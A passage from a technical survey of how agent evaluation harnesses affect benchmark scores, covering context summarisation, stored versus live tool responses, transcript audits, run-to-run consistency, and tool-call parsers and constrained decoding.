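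For coding agents, the cheaper method of masking old observations seems to be good enough. According to Yu and colleagues, Lindenbauer and colleagues found in *The Complexity Trap* (2025) that masking roughly halved costs while matching the results of summaries written by a language model. This makes sense for code, since an agent can reopen a file it needs again, whereas an agent can't recover a message that appeared on screen only once.

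In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the agent scored 70.2 with periodic summaries at an interval of five, slightly above its score with the full history, but only 60.5 at an interval of three. More frequent summaries may lose more detail, since each one can drop facts.

In AstroMemBench, summarising the agent's history raised its overall score but lowered its scores on some kinds of task. Wu and colleagues ran the agent with a context limit of 262,000 tokens, which held the complete history, and with a limit of 128,000, which made the harness summarise it. With the summarised history, the agent scored 3.5 points higher overall and 28.7 points higher on tasks about whether a transmission had reached the ground. It scored 9.0 points lower on tasks that required tracking the combined effects of several operations, and 6.2 points lower on tasks that required saving energy for later. With a different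 mix of tasks, summarising could therefore have lowered the overall score.

Wang and colleagues' own method leaves actions and observations alone and deletes only old reasoning. After each step, a second, smaller model reads the agent's reasoning and measures how predictable each paragraph is. The harness then deletes the most predictable 80% of the paragraphs, on the assumption that they contain the least information. These are the results on the full set of 260 tasks:

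| Type of task | Tasks | All reasoning kept | Most old reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| Office | 50 | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| Security | 60 | 47.8 | 70.7 |
| Web | 70 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| All | 260 | 69.9 | 71.8 |

With deletion, the average score rose by 1.9 points and the agent used 18.5% fewer tokens. But the whole gain came from the security tasks, and average scores fell on the other three types. Scores rose on 102 tasks, fell on 82 and stayed the same on 76. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 16% of the time if deletion made no difference.

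On a subset of 80 tasks, deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score from 44.2 to 64.2, almost as much as deleting all of the reasoning, which raised it to 67.4. If old reasoning had been misleading the agent, deleting 5% of it should have helped much less than deleting all of it. The gain may come from something else the modified runs had in common, such as how the harness wrote the edited reasoning back into the history.

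Wang and colleagues ran more informative experiments, in which they stopped the agent partway through a task and changed only what it could see. With its full history, the agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules for the result. It scored the same when it kept only its latest reasoning, 0.760 when it lost only the latest, and 0.675 when it lost all its reasoning. In another case, the agent had already written the relevant code to a file, and clearing its reasoning made no difference. They conclude that an agent needs its old reasoning until the plan or conclusion it contains is recorded elsewhere.

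The Wikipedia game keeps almost no record of what a model has worked out. If the model concludes at step 10 that Athens is a dead end, it can't write this down, and at step 15 its prompt contains only a list of titles. Potapov's maze agents scored higher when the harness had them write notes before each move, which may have helped by preserving such conclusions.

### Mistakes that stay in view

A history also preserves wrong decisions. One of the Wikipedia games had the target "Sječevac", a village in Croatia. Gemini 3 placed it correctly and got there from "Belgium" through "Croatia", "Zagreb" and "Samobor". Claude Opus 4.5 placed the village in Serbia and spent most of the next dozen steps on pages about Serbian towns. At step 15 it had reached "Croatia", three clicks from the target on Gemini's route. It wrote in its reasoning that its path had run through Serbian cities, then decided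 to go back to Serbia and never found the village.

The Serbian towns were in the history only because the model had already guessed Serbia, so they gave it no new evidence for that guess. Still, this one game, which Ziomek and colleagues present as a failure of knowledge, can't show that the visible path did any harm. At step 15, the model starts its reasoning by restating that the village is in Serbia, which it would probably have believed without the list.

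If visible errors make further errors more likely, the effect builds up over a long run. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong while its history is clean and 5% wrong once the history contains a mistake. Over 100 steps, it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with one if its error rate had stayed at 1%. In both cases, 37% of runs contain no mistakes. The extra mistakes occur only in runs that already contain one, so the effect would lower scores much more on a benchmark that gives partial credit than on one where a single mistake means failure.

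A rising error rate during a run doesn't establish that seeing past errors causes new ones, because the context also gets longer. An experimenter can separate the two effects by stopping a run at a chosen step and replacing the history with one of two versions of equal length, one correct and one with errors. The current position and the next decision must be the same in both. The Tower of Hanoi experiments with and without a visible history don't meet this standard, because they also differed in their prompts and in how the harness corrected errors.

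Past mistakes can also be useful, provided the history shows that they were mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested an agent at a point in a coding task where a command had just failed. When the agent could see the error message, which explained the failure, it went straight to editing the file. When they hid the message, the agent ran another command and got the same error.

A harness can also respond to repeated failures without relying on the model to notice them. When a desktop action fails in the same way for the third time, Yu and colleagues' harness advises the model to try something else, and after six identical failures it refuses to carry out the action again. It recognises only exact repeats, so it misses repeated clicks that differ by a few pixels. It also would not have helped Opus 4.5 in the search for Sječevac, where every click was valid and no observation marked Serbia as the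 wrong country.

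## Fixed, recorded and live tool responses

Much of an agent's history consists of tool responses, and some tools respond differently to the same call on different days. If one model searches the web in March and another in June, a page both need may disappear in between. A benchmark's designer can prevent such differences by controlling where the responses come from, but this makes the tools less like the ones agents use outside a test.

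### Four ways to answer a tool call

The most repeatable tool is a small program. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into 12,369 Python functions that always return the same output for the same input. A program can also return invented facts. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled some of their tools with fictional entities and events, so that a model could not know the answer without calling the tool.

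A second method is to record a real service. An older benchmark, ToolBench, connected models to thousands of real APIs, the interfaces programs use to call each other. According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), frequent changes to such interfaces often make the tools unusable. *StableToolBench* (2024) therefore stores each response under a key that combines the tool's category and name, the API's name and the call's arguments. An agent that repeats a stored call gets the stored response. For a new call, the server tries the real API, and if that is unavailable, a language model makes up a response. The server stores either result, so even a made-up response stays the same from then on. *Notation Matters* (2026) still used the benchmark, but ran only the tasks known to be solvable with the current server.

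The key leaves out the state of the environment, which does no harm when the tool is a dictionary. But if an agent lists a customer's bookings, cancels one and lists them again, the second list should be shorter, and a store with this kind of key would return the first list again. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Lightweight Tool Probing* when they showed agents examples of recorded responses. A file tool, for instance, may return a temporary identifier that is useless in any other session. They used the recordings only to show what responses look like, and the agent had to get its own identifiers from the environment. The examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75% on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calling.

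The designer can also have a language model imitate the tool throughout, or connect the agent to the live service.

| Source of the response | Does the same call get the same response? | How close is it to the real service? |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes, if the harness resets the state before each run | Includes only the behaviour its designer wrote |
| Recording | Yes, for calls already recorded | Real content, frozen at one date |
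| Imitation by a model | Only if the harness stores the responses | Realistic form, but the content may be wrong |
| Live service | Not necessarily | Complete, including outages and changes |

### Tools imitated by a model

Imitating a tool's responses is useful when testing on the live service would be dangerous. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses 281 tools from a company's production catalogue, with a language model writing their responses. With the live versions, agents could have changed real customers' data, and many of the services limited how often an agent could call them or had no separate test environment. The model fits each response to the tool's schema and a scenario, so the same tool can return different data for different customers.

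An imitated tool response can have the right format and still mislead. *Gecko* (2026) tested this indirectly on BFCL tasks by having a language model judge whether an agent's solution was correct. The judge accepted 96.7% of correct solutions when it saw responses from the real tools and 91.3% when it saw imitated ones. It rejected 87.5% of incorrect solutions in both cases. The imitations were good enough for most judgements, but the experiment measured the judge's accuracy, and an agent that bases a series of calls on imitated responses might be affected more.

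Error messages seem especially hard to imitate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. The researchers first restored the state from before each real call, so that any difference had to come from the simulator. A simulator built only from the tools' documentation produced generic errors, while the real server returned specific codes. A simulator based on observations of the real tools' behaviour matched the server much more closely. Such differences in error messages could affect scores considerably, since agents in ALFWorld did far better once their environment explained why an action had failed.

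*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model on records of real calls to imitate more than 7,000 APIs. A model trained this way could reproduce specific error codes, but only those that appear in the records.

### The live web against stored pages

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when stored pages replace the live web. The first author, Pengyu Zhu, had earlier proposed one shared harness with static environments, and UniACE is an attempt to build it. The harness runs seven existing benchmarks and keeps each one's own rules for success.

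Zhu and colleagues used retrieval tasks from two of the benchmarks for this comparison. BFCL's web-search questions require the agent to chain several facts together. In the research part of MultiAgentBench, a team of agents reads about existing work and proposes a new idea.

| Benchmark and model | Live web | Stored pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 | +34.5 |
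| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3 | 33.3 | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 | +37.7 |

The BFCL figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. The MultiAgentBench figures are a language-model judge's average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, multiplied by 20, so the lowest possible figure is 20. On the original scale, GPT-4o-mini rose from about 1.5 to 3.4.

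All four scores were higher with stored pages than with live ones, but the size of the increase depended on the model. Gemini's lead over Qwen on BFCL shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama on MultiAgentBench grew from 4.3 points to 35.0. An evaluator therefore can't correct live scores by adding the same constant to each.

Zhu and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what went wrong on the live web. One BFCL question asks who, in April 2025, was the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The expected answer is Zhang Yiming, from China. In one live run, the search engine returned an outdated Wikipedia extract that named Zhong Shanshan, and the agent gave his name. In another, the agent had to open the pages itself and was repeatedly blocked from Forbes. After 20 steps it named Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate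 in an article it had opened.

Another question required the name of a school's current headmaster. The stored pages included the school's welcome page and an announcement of the next headmaster, so the agent could tell the current headmaster from the next one. On the live web, the school's site blocked the agent, which ran out of steps while looking for another source. Site updates had removed other reference pages.

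Clutter was a third problem. A live Wikipedia page came back as about 13,000 characters, starting with menus and links. Qwen took 4.3 steps per question in both settings but read 126,900 tokens on the live web and 16,900 with stored pages. Clutter can't explain every gain from stored pages, though, because GPT-4o-mini read about the same amount in both settings and gained even more.

### What else changed with the stored pages

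Zhu and colleagues caution that these differences don't measure the effect of an unstable web, because the stored version also changes what evidence is available and how it is presented. They built the BFCL collection from the reference pages listed in the dataset, pages from another search, and irrelevant text. A language model then summarised the pages, and the agent searched the collection with a different search engine. The 34.5-point gain thus combines the effects of working links, a much smaller collection, shorter texts and a different ranking of results.

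For the billionaire question, the stored Forbes page was a record of only 176 characters. It named only Zhang and reported a rise to second place on a wealth ranking. It did not identify Zhang as the richest person from China, but an agent that finds only one candidate is likely to choose it.

Stored pages can also hide a flaw in a question. One BFCL question depends on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The reference answer is based on Rochester, New York, where Jones was born, but the live search results pointed to Endicott, where he went to school. The live agent looked up the mayor of Endicott, couldn't find the mayor's spouse and failed the question. The failure was partly due to the question's ambiguity, which didn't show up with stored pages because they led the agent to Rochester, as the answer key expected.

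A cleaner experiment would save the unedited pages that the live tool returned and serve them again from storage. Comparing this version with the summarised one would isolate the effect of the editing. Repeating the live runs on several dates would show how much changes in the web affect the score.

### Searching a fixed collection

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a fixed collection of documents to separate the search engine's contribution from the model's. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer, and it searched for pages that supported every clue. Human annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for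 those. The resulting benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

Each agent then ran with two search engines on the same documents. One was BM25, a traditional method that matches words, and the other was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a neural network to match meaning.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |
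| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

The better search engine added 14 to 22 points, and GPT-5 needed slightly fewer searches with it. On the live web, an unannounced change to the search engine could have an effect this large, which an evaluator might mistake for progress in the model.

In building the collection, Chen and colleagues dropped 436 of the original questions because o3 found no evidence, a page could not be downloaded or the annotators could not confirm the answer. The remaining questions may be easier on average. The search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this limit removed the answer from every document marked as containing it, so it may have caused some failures.

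The benchmark is still in use, and newer versions address the worry that a collection built around the answers makes searching too easy. *CORE* (November 2026), a study of search agents, used all 830 questions and also a version that moves them to ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web collection that other researchers built independently of the benchmark.

Small differences in score can be unreliable even when the document collection is fixed. In *CAFE* (2026), a small model answered 6.8% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions exactly after standard reinforcement learning and 7.7% after the researchers' method. The difference is about seven questions out of 830, which could easily be due to chance.

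### Finding tool failures in transcripts

A wrong answer counts the same in the final score whether a page was blocked or the agent searched poorly. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a published set of quality criteria, therefore requires tools to stay accessible throughout an evaluation. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tried to check this criterion and three others automatically by having language models read transcripts.

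In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, some commands timed out and some calls to outside services, such as a model that reads images, failed. These tool failures were hard to spot among the many failures to set up software, which count against the agent because CORE-Bench is meant to test setup.

The automatic readers made this distinction poorly, so they can help people choose which transcripts to check but can't establish that a benchmark's tools worked. After correcting for how they had chosen transcripts to check, Mohl and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the tool failures that people confirmed, but only 16% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of the confirmed failures. These estimates are rough, because people confirmed a clear tool failure in only 10 of the 167 transcripts they checked.

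Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts an auditor has to read. Suppose a share *v* of runs contains a tool failure and a reader notices a share *s* of these. The chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is:

(1 − *v* *s*)^*n*

If 5% of runs contain a failure and the reader misses nothing, the chance of finding no failures falls below 5% at 59 transcripts. A reader who notices only half of the failures needs 119. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but outages of a live service tend to cluster, so 59 transcripts from one afternoon without outages would provide much less assurance than 59 spread across the whole evaluation.

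### The same tools in another harness

Even when the tool responses are controlled, the rest of the harness can still affect the score. In its second contrast, UniACE compares the scores published by the benchmarks' creators with scores from the shared harness. The clearest example is τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by reading and changing a company's records. The records are local files, and the harness makes a fresh copy for each task, so the tools respond consistently.

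| τ-bench task and model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| Retail, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 35.2% | 44.0% |
| Airline, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.8% | 38.0% |

On the retail tasks, the order of the two models reversed. Based on some of the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short calls that the harness could run immediately, while GPT-4o wrote longer responses that delayed its calls or broke the format. They did not test this explanation separately. A language model plays the customer, so the conversations could also have differed between the two harnesses.

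Scores moved in both directions elsewhere too. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, apparently because the shared harness replaced a text format that had caused many parsing failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11.1 to 35.5 points on the three parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The shared harness's limit of 20 steps per agent may explain part of this loss, since about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's failure labels across the benchmarks were for reaching that limit.

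The contrast also appears on the live web. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same search tools in both harnesses when it was asked to name the headmistress of the school a football coach had attended. In BFCL's own harness, it answered that it did not know after three of its 20 steps. In the shared harness, it found the right name in five steps, or in eight when search results came without extracts. BFCL's prompt supplies the exact wording for giving up, and its harness accepts any plain text as a final answer. The shared harness accepts an answer only through a special tool call, and its prompt includes an example of a multi-step search. These features changed together, so the case doesn't show which one mattered.

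GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6 on MultiAgentBench in the shared harness with live search, down from a published 84.1. This drop is harder to interpret because the original benchmark scaled its scores differently.

A harness that runs more of a model's tool calls can also make the model look less safe. On Agent-SafetyBench, Llama 3.1 70B's share of safe interactions fell from 31.2% to 21.0% with such a harness. Zhu and colleagues think parsing failures in the original harness had stopped some unsafe actions.

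Many of the models in these comparisons are old. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an early chatbot model, and even DeepSeek-V3.2 is from 2025. Current models have had much more training in tool calling and may be less sensitive to such changes. The results are good evidence that a harness can reverse a ranking, but not that it would do so for today's top models.

### Agents that vary when their tools do not

An agent may act differently each time it runs, even with the same harness and fixed responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this with ten simulated tools for contacts, calendars, email and similar office work, which always returned the same response to the same call. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each at the common default temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

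The first measure compares the order in which two runs called their tools. It counts the tool calls that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and creates an event, and another skips the calendar, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87.

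The second measure compares the arguments of calls made at the same step. It divides the number of arguments the two calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two emails to the same person with different subject lines share one of three distinct arguments, for a score of 0.33. The average score was 0.69, falling to 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as helping someone prepare for the next day's meetings. The final replies matched word for word in less than 5% of comparisons.

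Many of these differences are harmless. For example, two subject lines can work equally well. Yagubyan found no clear link between success and the consistency of a model's arguments, but did find one between success and the consistency of its tool order. When the similarity in tool order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Part of this link follows from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it had called all the required tools. Hard or vague tasks may also cause both variation and failure.

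Yagubyan suggests that developers could monitor only the first two calls, since 60% of the differences between runs began there. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so there were few later steps at which they could diverge. Longer runs, like those in the database study, give early differences more steps in which to grow.

The six models are from 2025 or earlier, and no other temperatures were tested. But the results show that each task needs several runs even when the harness's tools are fully repeatable.

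### What fixed responses leave out

With fixed responses, evaluators can compare two models task by task, because both get the same response whenever they make the same call. They can also replay a failed run up to a chosen step, change one observation and continue from there. On the live web, the original page may no longer exist by the time someone examines the failure.

Deployed agents have to cope with failures that fixed tools never produce. Suppose two agents solve every task when their tools work, each task takes ten calls, and a live service fails on 10% of calls at random. An agent that gives up after its first failed call completes 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its tasks. An agent that retries each failed call once stops only when both attempts fail, which happens on 1% of calls, so it completes 0.99^10, or about 90%. Both agents would score 100% on a benchmark whose tools never fail.

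Delays and changes in content have similar effects. When the school's website blocked the agent, a more resourceful agent might have found the headmaster's name in a reliable news report. The stored version never tests this, because the school's page always opens. Zhu and colleagues therefore still consider live tests useful for measuring how robust a whole system is, provided nobody attributes the result to the model alone.

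A designer can put some of the difficulty back by programming a tool to time out on the same calls for every agent. This keeps the comparison fair and tests whether agents retry, but it covers only the failures the designer thought of, which are unlikely to include problems caused by a website's next redesign.

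## Schemas and parsers for tool calls

A model's text passes through several pieces of software before it reaches a tool, and a mismatch between two of them can block every call in a run without producing an error. This can happen whether the tool's responses are fixed or live.

### How a call disappears

The chat template turns the conversation and the tool schemas into a prompt and usually shows the model how to write a call. The parser then reads the model's output, often accepting calls in only one form, such as JSON between a certain pair of tags. It moves any call it can read into a separate field. If it can't read any, it leaves the field empty and treats the text as an ordinary message.

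An empty tool-call field can mean that the model chose not to call a tool, or that it wrote a call in a form the parser doesn't recognise. In both cases, the log shows a successful request and no calls.

Benchmarks can easily confuse a missing tool call with one that the parser can't read. *AgentRobustBench* labels any text without a readable call an "omitted tool call", which covers both refusals and calls that none of its parsing rules can read. *ToolFailBench* (2026) kept two of its 22 models off the main leaderboard because they had no executed calls on tasks that required a tool. Some of their answers still cited a tool and gave plausible values. The parser may have been partly responsible for the lack of executed calls from one of these models, Mistral-7B.

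### Replacing the template and the parser

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured the effect of a mismatch by testing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 200 tasks from the tool-calling benchmark BFCL. They kept the model's weights, the tasks and the scoring the same and changed only the adapter, which consists of the template and the parser.

The first adapter used the parser listed for the Qwen2.5 family in the documentation for vLLM, a common program for running models. The second used a parser that an outside developer had written for the coding models, with a matching template. With the second adapter, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on 100 single-turn tasks and from 0.00 to 0.19 on 100 multi-turn tasks.

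Wang and Sang then tested all four combinations and counted how many of the 200 first responses contained a call that the parser could read:

| | Standard template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard parser** | 0 | 0 |
| **Dedicated parser** | 0 | 196 |

The standard parser looks for JSON inside one kind of tag, but the model usually put its JSON in a code block. The dedicated parser looks for a different tag, which the model used only after seeing examples in the dedicated template. Someone who replaced the template and parser one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

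Most of the missing calls were in the model's text. With the standard adapter, 166 of the 200 responses contained JSON that named an available tool. When Wang and Sang ran a simple JSON extractor over the 100 stored single-turn responses, it recovered 97 calls, and BFCL's checker marked 92 correct. The mistake was using the standard parser, which correctly rejected text outside its format, with this model.

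### Larger models lost more calls

In a second experiment, the models attempted 100 programming problems and could call one tool, which ran tests on their code. Wang and Sang used the standard adapter with coding models of five sizes and with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The table gives counts out of 100.

| Parameters | Coding model: calls read | Coding model: unread text resembling a call | General model: calls read |
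|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 billion | 0 | 21 | 63 |
| 14 billion | 0 | 36 | 77 |
| 32 billion | 0 | 80 | 88 |

The larger coding models tried to call the tool much more often than the smaller ones, but the log shows no tool use by any of the five, so the benchmark's error grew with model size. The middle column comes from an automatic classifier. In a human check, about 10% of the responses it flagged were not real calls. It also missed calls beyond the first 4,000 characters of a response.

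The general models' calls became more readable as the models grew, so size alone doesn't cause the loss. In the newer Qwen3 family, whose format matches the standard parser, at most two responses in 100 contained a lost call at any size up to 8 billion parameters.

When a log shows no tool calls, telling the model more firmly to use its tools may not help. When Wang and Sang made tool use mandatory for the smallest coding model, the parser still found no calls, and the number of problems solved fell from 31 to 15. They recommend sending a test request that should produce a known call before an evaluation, then repeating the request with a setting that forces the model to call a tool.

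### Restored calls and solved tasks

On single-turn BFCL tasks, the call itself is the answer, so restoring the calls restores the score. On longer tasks, a call is only one step towards a solution. Wang and Sang ran the same 7-billion-parameter coding model on all 115 retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench:

| | Standard adapter | Dedicated adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Calls executed | 0 | 636 |
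| Tasks with at least one executed call | 0 | 103 |
| Tasks solved | 7 | 10 |

With the standard adapter, 789 of the agent's messages contained text resembling a tool call, but none of it reached a tool. The agent still solved seven tasks, presumably ones that required leaving the company's records unchanged.

Only three tasks had a different outcome with the dedicated adapter, and all three went from failure to success. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all three going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Getting below 5% would take at least six changes, all in the same direction. The adapter clearly restored the calls, but the experiment can't show whether this helped the agent solve more tasks.

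The programming problems gave a similar result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the dedicated adapter raised the number of readable calls from 0 to 84 and the number of problems solved from 53 to 62, a gain that was not statistically significant. On 300 randomly chosen problems, the number solved rose from 160 to 178, but this was not significant either after Wang and Sang corrected for multiple comparisons.

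They also trained two copies of the model by reinforcement learning, one with the broken parser and one with the working parser, and kept everything else the same. The tool ran 10 times during training with the broken parser and 16,844 times with the working one. After training, the copy with the broken parser solved 430 of 542 new problems, and the copy with the working parser solved 427. Each parser was tested in only one short training run, so the working parser might still help with longer training.

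### Enforcing the schema during generation

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything that would break the schema, whereas even a better parser can only read what the model has already written. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest.

In 22 of the 100 programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B tried to call the function it was supposed to write, such as one that checks the strength of a password, instead of the tool that runs tests. A more detailed tool description barely helped, and asking the model to think first increased the number of wrong calls to 59. When Wang and Sang enforced the schema, wrong calls fell from 22 to 0, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61. Correct first attempts also rose from 33 to 46, which better parsing alone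 could not have achieved.

However, the same model solved 80 problems when it wrote its calls as plain text in the ReAct format. The tool ran on 97 problems in both cases, so lost calls don't explain the difference. A tool-calling format can affect how well a model performs even when no calls are lost.

### Do required formats make models reason worse?

There is a mathematical argument that enforcement should do no harm. Let *P*(*y*\*) be the probability that a model writes the correct answer in the required format without enforcement, and let *Z*ₜ be the share of probability on allowed tokens at step *t* of that answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that enforcement changes the probability to:

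*P*(*y*\*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

Each *Z* is at most 1, so the result is never lower than *P*(*y*\*). Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and 20% of the probability at the first token goes to text that would break the format. Enforcing the format then raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The second condition fails when the format leaves no room to reason. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini hard mathematics problems and forced it to submit each answer as a function call. The model wrote only the function's arguments, without working through the problem first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

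When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same, enforcing the format maintained or improved the accuracy of 11 open models. The most consistent gains came from rules that also limited the answer, for example to exactly eight letters. Such rules give the model information about the answer, so better formatting doesn't fully explain those gains.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking models for a format causes most of the loss in accuracy. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats, including JSON. Free-text answers were 61.5% correct on average. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and enforcing the format lowered it to 55.7%.

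*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In its tests of three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's large loss contrasts with its gain in Wang and Sang's experiment, where the schema ruled out a specific mistake the model kept making. On a reasoning question, right and wrong answers usually both fit the schema.

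Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema can make tool calls much less accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar call. When Ray enforced the schema, the share of calls with correct contents fell from 91.5% to 48.0%, although every call had a valid format with or without enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. In one case, the model booked 180 minutes instead of 30.

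This result is hard to reconcile with the proof, because the model's calls were already valid and enforcement should have removed almost nothing. The enforced grammar may have forbidden harmless variations, such as a different order of fields, and led the model to produce text it would not normally write. The two setups may also have differed in some other way.

Newer and larger models generally handle required formats better. When Lee and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano to use a format, they found little or no loss in performance. Fan, however, found that JSON lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's prompt required many fields, including a check of each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. Lee and colleagues required only the reasoning and the answer. The length of the form and the token limit, rather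 than JSON itself, may therefore explain the different results.

The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in Fan's test with or without JSON. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of seven problems out of 133. This is weak evidence that even a strong model can lose accuracy when a task is near the limit of the model's ability.

Both sides agree that it helps to let the model reason first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's experiment, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% with no format. Lee and colleagues tried the same approach in 72 combinations of model, task and format, and it significantly improved results in 42 and worsened them in two.

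Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the schema can also carry information about what is correct. The direct evidence on tool calls is also mixed. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) replaced JSON with ordinary language, and tool-call accuracy rose by 18.4 percentage points across ten models. But they also separated choosing a tool from writing the reply, which may have helped by itself. In UniACE, by contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo did much better on database tasks when structured calls replaced a text format.

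### What to do with a malformed call

Unless the harness enforces the schema, some calls will be malformed, and benchmarks handle them in different ways:

- **Reject the call.** In Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, a script that fails with an error scores zero.
- **Return an error and continue.** The harness in Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, describes the mistake to the model, which can try again within a limit of eight turns.
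- **Repair the call.** One of the baseline agents in *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) uses the schema to correct common errors in arguments.
- **Run the task again.** *HippoCamp* (2026) restarts a task if the output is empty or unreadable, but not if it is readable and wrong.

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Two models attempt 100 tasks that need one call each. Model A writes 20 malformed calls, and 90% of the rest are correct. Model B writes none, and 80% of its calls are correct. Assume that A's formatting errors are unrelated to task difficulty.

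| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 72 | 80 |
| Return an error and allow one retry | 86 | 80 |
| Repair half of the malformed calls | 81 | 80 |
| Run again until the call is readable | 90 | 80 |

If the benchmark rejects malformed calls, model A gets 90% of its 80 readable calls right and scores 72, eight points behind model B. A retry makes 16 of the other 20 calls readable, which adds about 14 correct ones. Without the rejection rule, B trails A by up to ten points.

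In Ray's main experiment, three small models gave the right answer 19.7% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it, but 12.0% of their outputs were both right and usable. Enforcing JSON brought both figures to 11.0%. Enforcement therefore lowered the score by 8.7 points if the grader accepted right answers in broken JSON, but by only one point if it rejected them.

The best rule for malformed calls depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the deployed software will reject them, the benchmark should probably do the same. If formatting is incidental, rejecting calls can hide the ability being tested, as in the database study, where fixing missing braces reversed a comparison. Repairing calls is also risky, because a program can turn an unclear call into one the model didn't intend. When Du and colleagues let a model repair failed code for their training data,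 they checked that the repaired code still performed the same kind of operation on the same resource.

Reporting malformed calls separately makes scores easier to interpret under any of these rules. In Ouajdi and colleagues' tests, turning on Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning mode cut calls to nonexistent tools from 18.1% to 3.2% of attempts, while calls with bad syntax or arguments rose from 0.5% to 2.6%. A success rate alone would not show either change.

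### How much one action may contain

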